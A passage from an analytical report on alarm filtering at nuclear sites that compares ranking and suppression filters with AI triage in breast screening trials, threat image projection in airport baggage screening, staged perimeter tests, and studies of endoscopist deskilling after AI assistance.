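P<sub>F</sub> = Σ s<sub>i</sub> × o<sub>i</sub>

where s<sub>i</sub> is the share of intruders' alarms that the filter places at level i, and o<sub>i</sub> is the chance that the operator opens an alarm at that level in time. The table combines the shares from Zhou's 90% reliable aid with the behaviour of the Berlin participants. They come from different tasks, so the totals are only illustrative.

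| Level | Share of threats | Opened, as by students who could not check | Opened, as by participants who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Warning | 10% | 67% | 92% |
| Possible safe | 7% | 3% | 92% |
| Safe | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Threats effectively passed | | 87% | 95% |

If operators behaved like the students who could not check, a filter that hid nothing would pass fewer threats than one that openly hid every "safe" image and whose operators opened the rest (90%). If they behaved like the participants who could check with a click, the filter that hid nothing would pass more. Whether ranking is safer than suppression therefore depends less on the software than on how quickly operators can open a low-ranked clip and how often they do.

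One clear advantage of a ranked list is that the site can measure o<sub>i</sub>. The console can record which alarms an operator opened, how soon, and for how long. If operators open only one in 30 alarms at the lowest level, managers can ask whether they would have approved a filter that deleted that level. An operator who hears of a cut fence by radio can also go back to the alarms he skipped.

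Viewing times would also show when an operator enters "rain" for a whole page of low-ranked alarms without playing a clip. An operator who closes a clip after half a second has probably read the label without examining the picture.

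## Breast screening with AI triage

A log of opened and skipped alarms shows how operators use a ranked list, but not how many intruders they skipped. Breast screening programmes can count the cancers that readers miss, because these usually grow until the woman or her doctor notices them. Swedish researchers counted missed cancers this way in Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial of a ranking system.

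Like guards, radiologists in breast screening look at images that nearly always show nothing wrong. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and they typically find cancer in five to seven of every 1,000 women. Radiologists are in short supply, so the programmes, like overloaded alarm stations, have a reason to buy software.

### How the Swedish trial worked

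Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned women to two groups. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with high scores, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. It did not suppress any images.

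*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms had one reader each. That works out to 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% measured in the trial.

Ranking makes sense because the software puts most findable cancers near the top. A Norwegian study, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, applied an AI system to old mammograms from one county. Of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 880 (93%) received the highest of ten scores, so a second reader who sees only the top-scoring mammograms would still see nearly all of those cancers.

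Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trial's three published analyses, which supply the rates in the table.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom readers cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

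The AI group's radiologists did about half as many readings and found 29% more cancers, a statistically significant increase, without calling back more healthy women.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, quotes the trial's researchers on its website as saying that radiologists were shown the marks and risk information "to introduce a beneficial bias". The designers wanted readers to rely on the software, which improves results overall if it is right often enough. In smaller experiments that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or when it missed a cancer. Similarly, Skitka's students scored better overall with the aid but did worse wherever it failed. MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the second reader as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

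### Counting what the readers missed

An interval cancer is diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Swedish women are screened every one and a half to two years, and the researchers counted these cancers after two years of follow-up. They found 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group.

The count is valuable because it comes from outside the screening system. A woman who finds a lump goes to a doctor whatever score the software gave her mammogram.

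Not every interval cancer was missed at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw possible signs of cancer in 37 and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Some tumours had presumably been too small to see or had not yet formed. Such tumours do not invalidate the comparison in MASAI, because randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of them.

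The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be chance, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". The ratio between the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI group's true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower than the control group's to 18% higher. If the 12% reduction is real, a trial would need about 570,000 women for an even chance of confirming it. The result supports the more modest claim that halving the readings did not cause a large rise in interval cancers. Fewer interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer were of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), though Sánchez presents these differences as descriptive.

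The statistically significant rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have done harm, but all of them raise the sensitivity. None of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

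Sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of Google's system, followed women for 39 months and put the first reader's sensitivity at 44%. MASAI's figure was 74%. Some of the gap arises because MASAI's figure is for two readers, but longer follow-up also reveals more cancers.

### Why a nuclear site has no such count

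The nearest things a site has to interval cancers are signs that the filter missed an intruder, such as a cut fence found on patrol or missing material found in an inventory. But an intruder who climbs the fence, studies the layout and leaves may never be discovered.

Pooling the records of many sites would not help much. Suppose that 100 sites each meet one intruder a century and that their filters pass 90% of them on to operators. The filters would miss one intruder every ten years, and the sites would learn of it only if the intruder left a trace. The MASAI trial had 175 interval cancers, which were too few to show whether the AI reduced them. The 100 sites would need 1,750 years to collect as many misses.

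Random audits of suppressed alarms did little for Deliberate Motion Analytics, but they would work far better in breast screening, because a reviewer who rereads a few thousand cleared mammograms can expect to find one or two cancers.

### Software that clears images alone

MASAI kept a radiologist for every mammogram, but a Spanish trial called AITIC tested a system that removes the radiologist from most of them. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the trial in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the results. The software scored each of 31,301 examinations from 1 to 10, classed those scoring 7 or less as normal, and sent the rest to two radiologists, who read them with its help. Separately, two radiologists read every examination without AI, as is standard, so each woman served as her own control.

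| | Two readers, no AI | AI clears low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only this method found | 24 | 54 |
| Women called back for tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Of the 24 cancers that the AI method missed and the usual readers caught, 11 were among the 19,917 examinations that the software had cleared. The other 13 were in examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help, so human readers accounted for slightly more of these misses than the filter did.

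The results fit the detection formula that includes a filter. The two methods together found 252 cancers. The software passed 241 of them (96%) to the radiologists, who caught 228 (95% of those), so the AI method found 90% of the total. Without a filter, the readers found 79%. These figures leave out cancers that both methods missed, so all the percentages are too high, but each of those cancers would count as a miss for both methods.

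Part of the readers' improvement came from a greater readiness to call women back. If the 252 cancers are taken to be all there were, d′ rose from about 2.5 to 3.0 and the response criterion fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. The call-back rate rose by nearly 15% in relative terms, although the trial had allowed at most 5%. The examinations the radiologists read also contained about 21 cancers per 1,000 instead of eight. The low-prevalence experiments suggest that this would help somewhat, but as in MASAI, the design cannot separate that benefit from the benefit of the marks.

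Nine of the 11 cancers that the software cleared were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine several X-rays into a three-dimensional picture and made up fewer than half of all examinations. A filter can perform well overall and still be weak on one kind of input, so an alarm station would need separate results for each type of sensor, and for fog as well as clear weather.

Having one person read each cleared examination would have added 19,917 readings and cut the workload saving from 64% to 32%. It would have recovered at most those 11 cancers, about one for every 1,800 readings, compared with one for every 316 under the usual method. A programme that cannot hire enough radiologists might reasonably decide against the extra readings, especially since the software and its readers still found more cancers overall.

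Other research suggests similar losses. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of past examinations in which software could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, among patients without earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations that the software rated low risk. The software gave 64% of examinations that rating, so clearing them unread would have missed about 5% of the cancers the radiologists found.

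These losses are minimum figures because they include only cancers that a radiologist could see at the time. AITIC could not measure interval cancers because doctors presumably acted on a finding from either method, so a woman the software had wrongly cleared could still get treatment. No trial appears to have counted interval cancers among women whose mammograms only software had read.

On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read each of the others. Vara says this is the first such certificate for breast screening. Whether screening programmes use the software will depend on national guidelines.

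The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study behind the certificate did not test AI clearing mammograms alone, because radiologists read every image. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

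Vara relies partly on a monitoring system that, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026), tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and call-back rate, and can return a site to full human reading if any of these goes outside set limits. Such monitoring is needed because images can vary between settings. When the British researchers ran Google's system at 12 live sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold.

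A falling detection rate quickly exposes only large failures. An average site in the German study found about 12 cancers a month. If the software began to hide half of them, the drop would stand out from ordinary variation in about six weeks, but if it hid one in ten, this would take nearly three years. Changes in equipment or in the spread of scores might give an earlier warning, and a nuclear site could monitor those too. Its detection rate for intruders would not reveal a failure, because that rate is zero in almost every year whether the filter works or not.

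### What an alarm station can copy

MASAI's researchers showed early on that the AI cut radiologists' work by 44%, but they waited to count the interval cancers, those found between screenings. The developer of an alarm filter has only the first kind of result, a reduction in workload. Sites can't wait for real intrusions to measure misses, but they can record how many staged ones the filter and operator miss, and report that beside the number of alarms removed.

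AITIC's design would also work in alarm stations. A site could run a new filter silently for a year while its operators kept assessing every alarm, and then examine each person whose alarm the filter would have dropped, including staff testers and authorised workers. That would expose gross faults before anyone relied on the filter.

MASAI's division of labour would suit sites with fewer alarms better. At Y-12's estimated 860 alarms a day, one look at each takes nearly 11 hours of work, which an operator and colleagues could spread over the day's shifts. The operator in the secondary alarm station could then independently assess the top-ranked tenth in about an hour. On a day with 5,000 alarms, one look at each would occupy almost three people around the clock, and the site would have to group alarms or suppress some. The benefit of each look also depends on the operator's attention and skill,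 and clinicians may lose some skill when software shares the work.

In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to call the woman back but the AI had flagged the mammogram, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again at the areas the AI had marked. In an alarm station with the same arrangement, the operator would assess and close each alarm before seeing any label, and the software could then reopen it. The label could not sway the operator's first judgement, but the arrangement would save no work.

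Screening also gives developers many real cases to learn from, whereas alarm filters have to learn from staff who pretend to be intruders. The software in MASAI was trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*, and the German study alone included about 2,900 cancers.

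Tumours also do not adapt to the software, so if it passes 96% of cancers to a radiologist, a new patient with cancer has roughly that chance of reaching one. An intruder who knew which movements or sensors an alarm filter handled badly would choose them, and his chance of being noticed could be far lower than the average in any trial.

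## Artificial threats inserted into airport screening

A nuclear site that never encounters a real intruder can stage intrusions. Real bombs are similarly rare at airports, so many airports use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener finds it. These images are one kind of seeded event, an artificial or staged threat that an organisation inserts to test or train its people or equipment.

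The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

### How a projected threat works

In cabin baggage screening, software inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb at a random position in the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it, in case the bag also holds a real threat. If it was not, colleagues search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. Screeners also get a message when they miss a fictional item.

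Screeners of hold baggage often work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them images of whole bags that do not exist. Some of these bags are harmless, which lets the airport count false alarms, meaning harmless bags that the screener flags as threats, as well as misses. This would not work at a cabin checkpoint, where the screener can see the real bag go by.

Airports use the results to measure screeners' performance. European Union rules require extra training for anyone whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on the same figure. The messages also train and motivate screeners, who would otherwise almost never learn whether they had been right. The projected items make threats appear more often, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

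### How well the scores measure a screener

A screener's score is useful only if it is repeatable. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, tested this by comparing each screener's hit rate on even days with their hit rate on odd days. The closer the correlation is to 1, the more the score reflects something stable about the person rather than luck. For 333 cabin baggage screeners, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. For 74 hold baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

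Hofer and Schwaninger suggested two reasons for the gap. The cabin images were so easy that nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, which left few differences to measure. The cabin software also inserted each threat into whatever bag came through, so one screener might get a gun in an empty bag and another the same gun behind a laptop.

A much larger study gives a better idea of how many tests a site needs. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 cabin screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about an individual, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took 159 projected threats per screener in the first half-year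 and 324 in the last. The number rose because hit rates had climbed to around 90% and the screeners' scores had bunched together.

The scores also predicted how well screeners detected real objects. Auditors regularly tried to carry real or imitation weapons through the checkpoint, and the screeners caught 79% of them in about 1,200 tests. The study estimated that a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing such a test, which would raise the detection rate from 79% to about 85%. But hit rates were higher for projected threats than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean that the screener would find 90% of real bombs.

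Screeners can also raise their hit rate by stopping more bags. Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners individually stopped between 0% and 19% of ordinary bags. Suppose one screener finds 80% of the projected threats and stops 1% of harmless bags, while another finds 90% and stops 15%. The second has the better TIP score but a much lower sensitivity (a d′ of about 2.3 against 3.2). Cabin systems cannot properly correct for false alarms, because they record real finds in the same category, and many of the bags that screeners reject contain forbidden liquids or a laptop that should have been in a tray.

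With enough events, an airport can also see when screeners perform worse. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security work, cites a study of TIP data in which performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Whether it improves detection

The evidence that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats is weaker than the evidence that it measures their performance. Hit rates rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but this could reflect experience, training, better hiring or familiarity with the test items.

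The airport's figures make it plausible that screeners learned to recognise the objects in the test images. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 threat images, made from some 250 objects shown from four angles. An average screener saw 345 projected threats per half-year, about half of them from each library. Over four years, the screener would have seen each object in a library five or six times, and each time a message confirmed what it was. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year, so most objects could have stayed in use throughout. A screener who had learned to recognise those 250 objects would score well but might still miss a bomb of a new design.

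None of these studies compared people who worked with TIP to people who worked without it. More frequent targets helped Wolfe's observers and the camera watchers that FMLink described, but TIP changes prevalence less than either experiment did. At the airport in Buser's study, threats appeared in 2.9% of images, close to the prevalence at which Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed the most tools. Raising the rate from almost zero to one image in 35 may still help a good deal if detection depends on the logarithm of frequency, as it did in the game Airport Scanner.

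More frequent threats should also make people more willing to report one. A needless alarm at an airport leads to a few minutes' search of a bag, but at a nuclear site it sends armed guards to the fence. A site that inserted artificial events often would have to count these needless responses to know the burden on its guards.

### Images that look fake

A screener could also pass the test by spotting signs that the threat was projected. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from 14 machines at an airport. The screeners found visible faults, called artefacts, in 24% of the images and an unrealistic situation in 26%. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images.

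Some of the bombs the software projected seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others floated at an angle among neatly packed belongings. Some situations were also unrealistic, such as a large weapon lying in plain view in a tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues found a problem in 65% of the images with a threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a threat projected into a bag.

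Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners to find out how much artefacts inflate the scores. Threats that were badly aligned with the objects around them were easier to find, probably because an object at an odd angle draws attention before the viewer recognises it. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find. They estimated that removing the alignment fault from every image would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

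The choice of bags mattered far more. When the researchers left out images of uncluttered baggage, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Someone smuggling a bomb would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a test that often uses nearly empty ones overstates the screener's ability, even if every image looks perfect. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats into fuller bags. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest items when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

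### Inserted threats in surveillance video

An alarm station would need to insert artificial threats into video. *Threat image projection in CCTV* (Neil, Thomas and Baker, 2007) proposed superimposing threat images at random on the live pictures that camera operators watch. The UK Home Office's scientific branch had previously tested operators with recorded video, but the operators knew they were being tested and probably concentrated harder than usual. The proposed method would measure operators during a normal shift.

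In a later trial, reported in *CCTV* (*Security Journal*), 73 people watched 90 minutes of video from an industrial plant. One group saw ordinary footage, another saw it with inserted graphic objects, and a third saw it with inserted objects related to the behaviour they were looking for. The insertions seemed to improve alertness, but the effect was not statistically significant. With about 24 people per group, the trial could have detected only a large benefit. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, which appears to describe the same participants, reports that 42 of them were working camera operators and that attention rose and fell differently from person to person.

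The objects inserted in that trial were meant to keep people alert, whereas TIP adds a fictional threat to an image that the screener must judge anyway. An alarm clip is more like a bag image than like continuous video, because it arrives as a separate item, lasts a few seconds, and requires the operator to record a cause. Software could therefore insert a fictional clip and score the response. No trial of this with nuclear alarm station operators appears to be public.

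A fictional clip would also be easy to get wrong. An artificial figure might cast no shadow, stand still in a wind that moves everything else, or leave no footprints in snow. A site could avoid these faults by recording its own staff crossing each zone and replaying a clip when the weather and light match. It would have to keep recording, because operators would soon recognise old clips by a colleague's jacket or a tree that had since lost its leaves.

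### The tests nuclear sites already run

Nuclear plants already stage a large number of crossings to test their sensors. Horowitz sets out two schedules from Regulatory Guide 5.44.

Under one, staff do a simple operational test of every zone at least once every seven days, in random order. Twice a year they also run the 30-crossing performance test from the first section on each zone, using the approach an adversary would find easiest, and consider which weather most favours an intruder. If the sensor misses one of the 30 crossings, staff check the system for malfunctions.

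The other schedule replaces both with one performance test of each zone per week. A sensor passes if it detects at least 50 of the year's 52 crossings. If it detects fewer, staff look for the fault and start again. They must also repeat the traditional test after repairs or an outage.

The 50-of-52 test is easier to pass than the 30-of-30 test. A sensor that detects only 90% of crossings would pass the first about 10% of the time and the second about 4% of the time. The weekly schedule therefore falls slightly short of the NRC's goal of 95% confidence, and a pass gives that confidence only that the sensor detects at least about 88% of crossings. But the weekly schedule is less likely to fail a good sensor. One that detects 98% of crossings would fail the yearly test only about 9% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for the 30-of-30 test. Spreading the tests over a year also exposes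 the sensor to snow, fog and summer grass.

Neither schedule tests the operator's performance, because a test succeeds when the system raises an alarm. Operators still see many of these staged intruders. A perimeter with 30 zones would have 1,560 operational tests a year under the first schedule and 1,800 performance crossings, which together come to about nine a day. Y-12 has an estimated 860 alarms a day. At a site with that many, testers would cause about 1% of alarms, which is at the bottom of the range that airports use for TIP.

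The tests probably do little to make operators expect intruders, since they presumably know when a test is under way. With a filter, the tests could do harm. If the filter removed 99% of nuisance alarms and passed nearly all the tests, about half the alarms on the screen would come from testers. The operator would see a person at the fence several times a day and learn that it was always a colleague.

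### Before the filter or after it

At the airport in Buser's study, the X-ray machines had no automated explosives detection, so each projected threat tested only the screener. Whoever runs an alarm station with a filter has to choose where in the chain to insert a seeded event. The table uses figures from the earlier comparison of two sites, in which sensors detect 95% of intruders, the filter passes 90% of those, and the operator recognises 95% of what reaches him.

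| Seeded event | What it tests | Share that the site would catch |
|---|---|---|
| A person crosses the perimeter | Sensors, filter and operator | 81% |
| Artificial sensor signals enter the filter | Filter and operator | 86% |
| A clip appears on the console | Operator | 95% |

The last kind is the cheapest and the most similar to what airports do. A site that used nothing else would report 95% and not find out that the filter was dropping one intruder in ten, because detecting those misses requires events that start before the filter.

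However, if the operator fails to report a staged intruder inserted before the filter, that result alone does not show whether he overlooked the alarm or the filter suppressed it. The site can tell which by recording the filter's decision on every seeded event. For the 100 events sent to the filter in the table, the site would record about 90 as passed, and the operator recognised 85 or 86 of those.

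Routine perimeter tests could supply much of this information at little extra cost. If the site recorded whether the filter passed each of the year's 1,560 weekly tests, it would know the filter's pass rate for such crossings to within about 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 95%, the break-even point for the site with the good operator.

The figure would apply only to people who cross as the testers do. A learned filter could make it especially misleading if the developers trained the filter on recordings of the same tests, because the filter might have learned the testers' clothing, pace and usual route. This is the stale-library problem, except that the software rather than the screener would have learned the test material. The site would need to keep some test crossings out of the training examples and vary who makes the crossings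 and how.

Artificial signals can cover situations that are hard to stage, such as an intruder crawling through a blizzard, but they are difficult to produce. A filter like Deliberate Motion Analytics compares radar with video, so an artificial intruder has to appear in both at the same time and place. A video filter might also react to the edges of a pasted figure, much as screeners noticed badly aligned bombs. Replaying the raw sensor signals from a real staged crossing would avoid this. The software would have to add them to the live signals without removing any, because otherwise a real intruder could cross unseen during the test.

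Clips inserted at the console are still useful because they give each operator far more practice than live crossings can. In service, the operator judges only alarms that the filter has passed, so a test of how accurately he does that work should use clips of staged crossings that the filter passed. His score will be too low if the clips also include faint figures that the filter would have dropped, and too high if they show only people walking upright in daylight.

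Operators might also check more if they heard about staged intruders whose alarms the filter had suppressed. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people checked more after encountering a faulty diagnosis. Learning that a tester crossed zone 14 that morning without an alarm would give an operator a reason to look at the cameras when the console is quiet, which ordinary work would never do.

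### How often to insert a test

If a site wanted seeded clips to make up 2% of the alarms its operators see, it would need about 18 clips a day at 860 alarms a day. If a filter cut the nuisance alarms to nine a day, the site would need only one clip every five or six days. An operator who worked 220 eight-hour shifts a year would then take more than seven years to see 100 clips, the number of events that gave Buser's screeners a reliability of 0.7.

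One clip per shift would be more useful. Each operator would see 100 clips in under six months, and about a quarter of the alarms on his screen would be tests, not counting any staged crossings. The station would run about 1,100 clips a year, or about 110,000 for each real intruder if one came per century.

### Keeping a real alarm from passing as a test

Those odds are the main danger of seeded events. An operator could easily dismiss a real alarm as a test, just as the hammering at Y-12 was put down to maintenance work. The airports' basic safeguard is to make the screener report the threat before finding out whether it was fictional. An alarm station would need the same order, with the software revealing a test only after the operator has classed the alarm as an intruder.

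The operator might still wait for the message before calling the guards. Pausing for ten seconds would use a fifth of the time he had to decide in the first section's example. It would be safer if the button that reports an intruder alerted the guards directly and the software cancelled the alert when the clip was a test. If the software failed, the guards would respond to a test rather than miss a real intruder. An attacker could target the cancel signal, so the site would have to protect it as carefully as the sensors.

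Buser and colleagues repeat an old warning that a screener who expects only fictional threats may conclude that a bag is safe when the system shows that it contains no fictional item. At an alarm station, most people who turn out not to be tests would be authorised workers in the wrong place, so operators could start to assume that anyone who is not a test is probably a worker. Airports counter this with covert tests that use real objects, which remind screeners that the software does not insert every threat. A nuclear site could do the same with occasional unannounced crossings by staff, but it would need strict safety rules because armed guards might mistake a tester for an intruder, a risk that inserted clips avoid.

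After each inserted clip, the console should show the operator the real video from the same camera and period, just as the airport system shows the bag's image without the bomb. The clip also has to appear in both alarm stations, since the two operators must agree on each alarm. This would reveal whether the second operator examines the clip or simply agrees with the first.

After the test, the site's records should list the seeded alarms separately. If they stayed in the ordinary log, they would distort the counts of nuisance alarms, and a developer who later trained the filter on that log could teach it that people at the fence are harmless.

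## Colonoscopy before and after AI assistance

A site that tested its operators with inserted clips before installing a filter could test them again later to see whether they had become worse at assessing alarms unaided. No published study appears to have done this in an alarm station. The closest equivalent is a Polish medical study that compared doctors' unaided work before and after they began to use AI. It has become the main evidence for deskilling, the loss of a skill when a machine takes over the work that kept it in practice.

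The doctors were endoscopists, who examine the colon with a camera and remove polyps, small growths on its wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers. The AI analyses the video during the examination and marks anything that looks like a polyp.

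### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations, while doctors were getting used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for 27.6 years on average.

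| | Examinations | Doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

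The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six). The drop in detection therefore seems to have been among the less dangerous growths. These may also take the most careful search to find, so if the doctors searched less carefully, they would probably miss these first.

### Objections to the finding

The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas and on how well doctors look, and nobody had an independent count of the adenomas. Between the two periods, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. The adjustment covered both changes, but it grouped age only as under 60 or over. For more than a third of the patients, the researchers did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

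Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free time to examine people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. That count omits the screening examinations that the centres had stopped doing, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. This weakens a suggestion by Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), that tired or hurried doctors might explain the fall. But the people from the waiting lists may well have had fewer adenomas, which could also explain it. Sánchez, whose review found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine only in this study, adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

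The results on AI days also suggest that something besides lost skill affected detection. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the Polish patients had stayed the same and the software had worked as well as in those trials, doctors using AI should have found adenomas in about 36% of examinations. They found them in 25.3%, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps the patients had fewer adenomas, the software helped less than in the trials, or the doctors searched less carefully on AI days too. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill through using AI.

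The size of the fall also varied between centres. The two with the highest rates fell from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%, while the other two fell from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an ordinary result to follow an unusually good one. This would explain why the centres with the highest rates fell furthest, but less well why none of the four improved.

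Even if the fall was real, the doctors may have kept their skill and used it less. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov propose that endoscopists with AI look for its marks instead of polyps. They cite a 2022 experiment by Troya and others in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when AI was on. If so, the Polish result would be closer to the inattention seen in flight simulators, and the fall might disappear once doctors stopped expecting help.

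### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

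| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rate did not improve with the AI, and it showed no measurable fall afterwards. Judging by the confidence interval, a lasting fall to below about 23% is unlikely. The other doctors improved while the AI marked polyps for them, but their final rate without it was no better than their first, after adjustment for differences between the patients (odds ratio 1.03).

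Both studies may be right. The Norwegian trial ignored polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish loss seems to have been among less advanced growths. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. An alarm station would be more like the Polish centres in this respect, because the filter stays in use and the operator needs his unaided skill when it fails.

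*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the Polish result more directly. It studied a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors' skills may change for other reasons over such a long period, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

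Given the three studies, a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors looks unlikely, but a smaller one while the AI is in use is still possible. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorously designed trials.

### The ironies of automation

The general argument for expecting deskilling is much older than AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and people supervised. Designers automated whatever they could, often because they thought people unreliable, and left operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when the automation failed.

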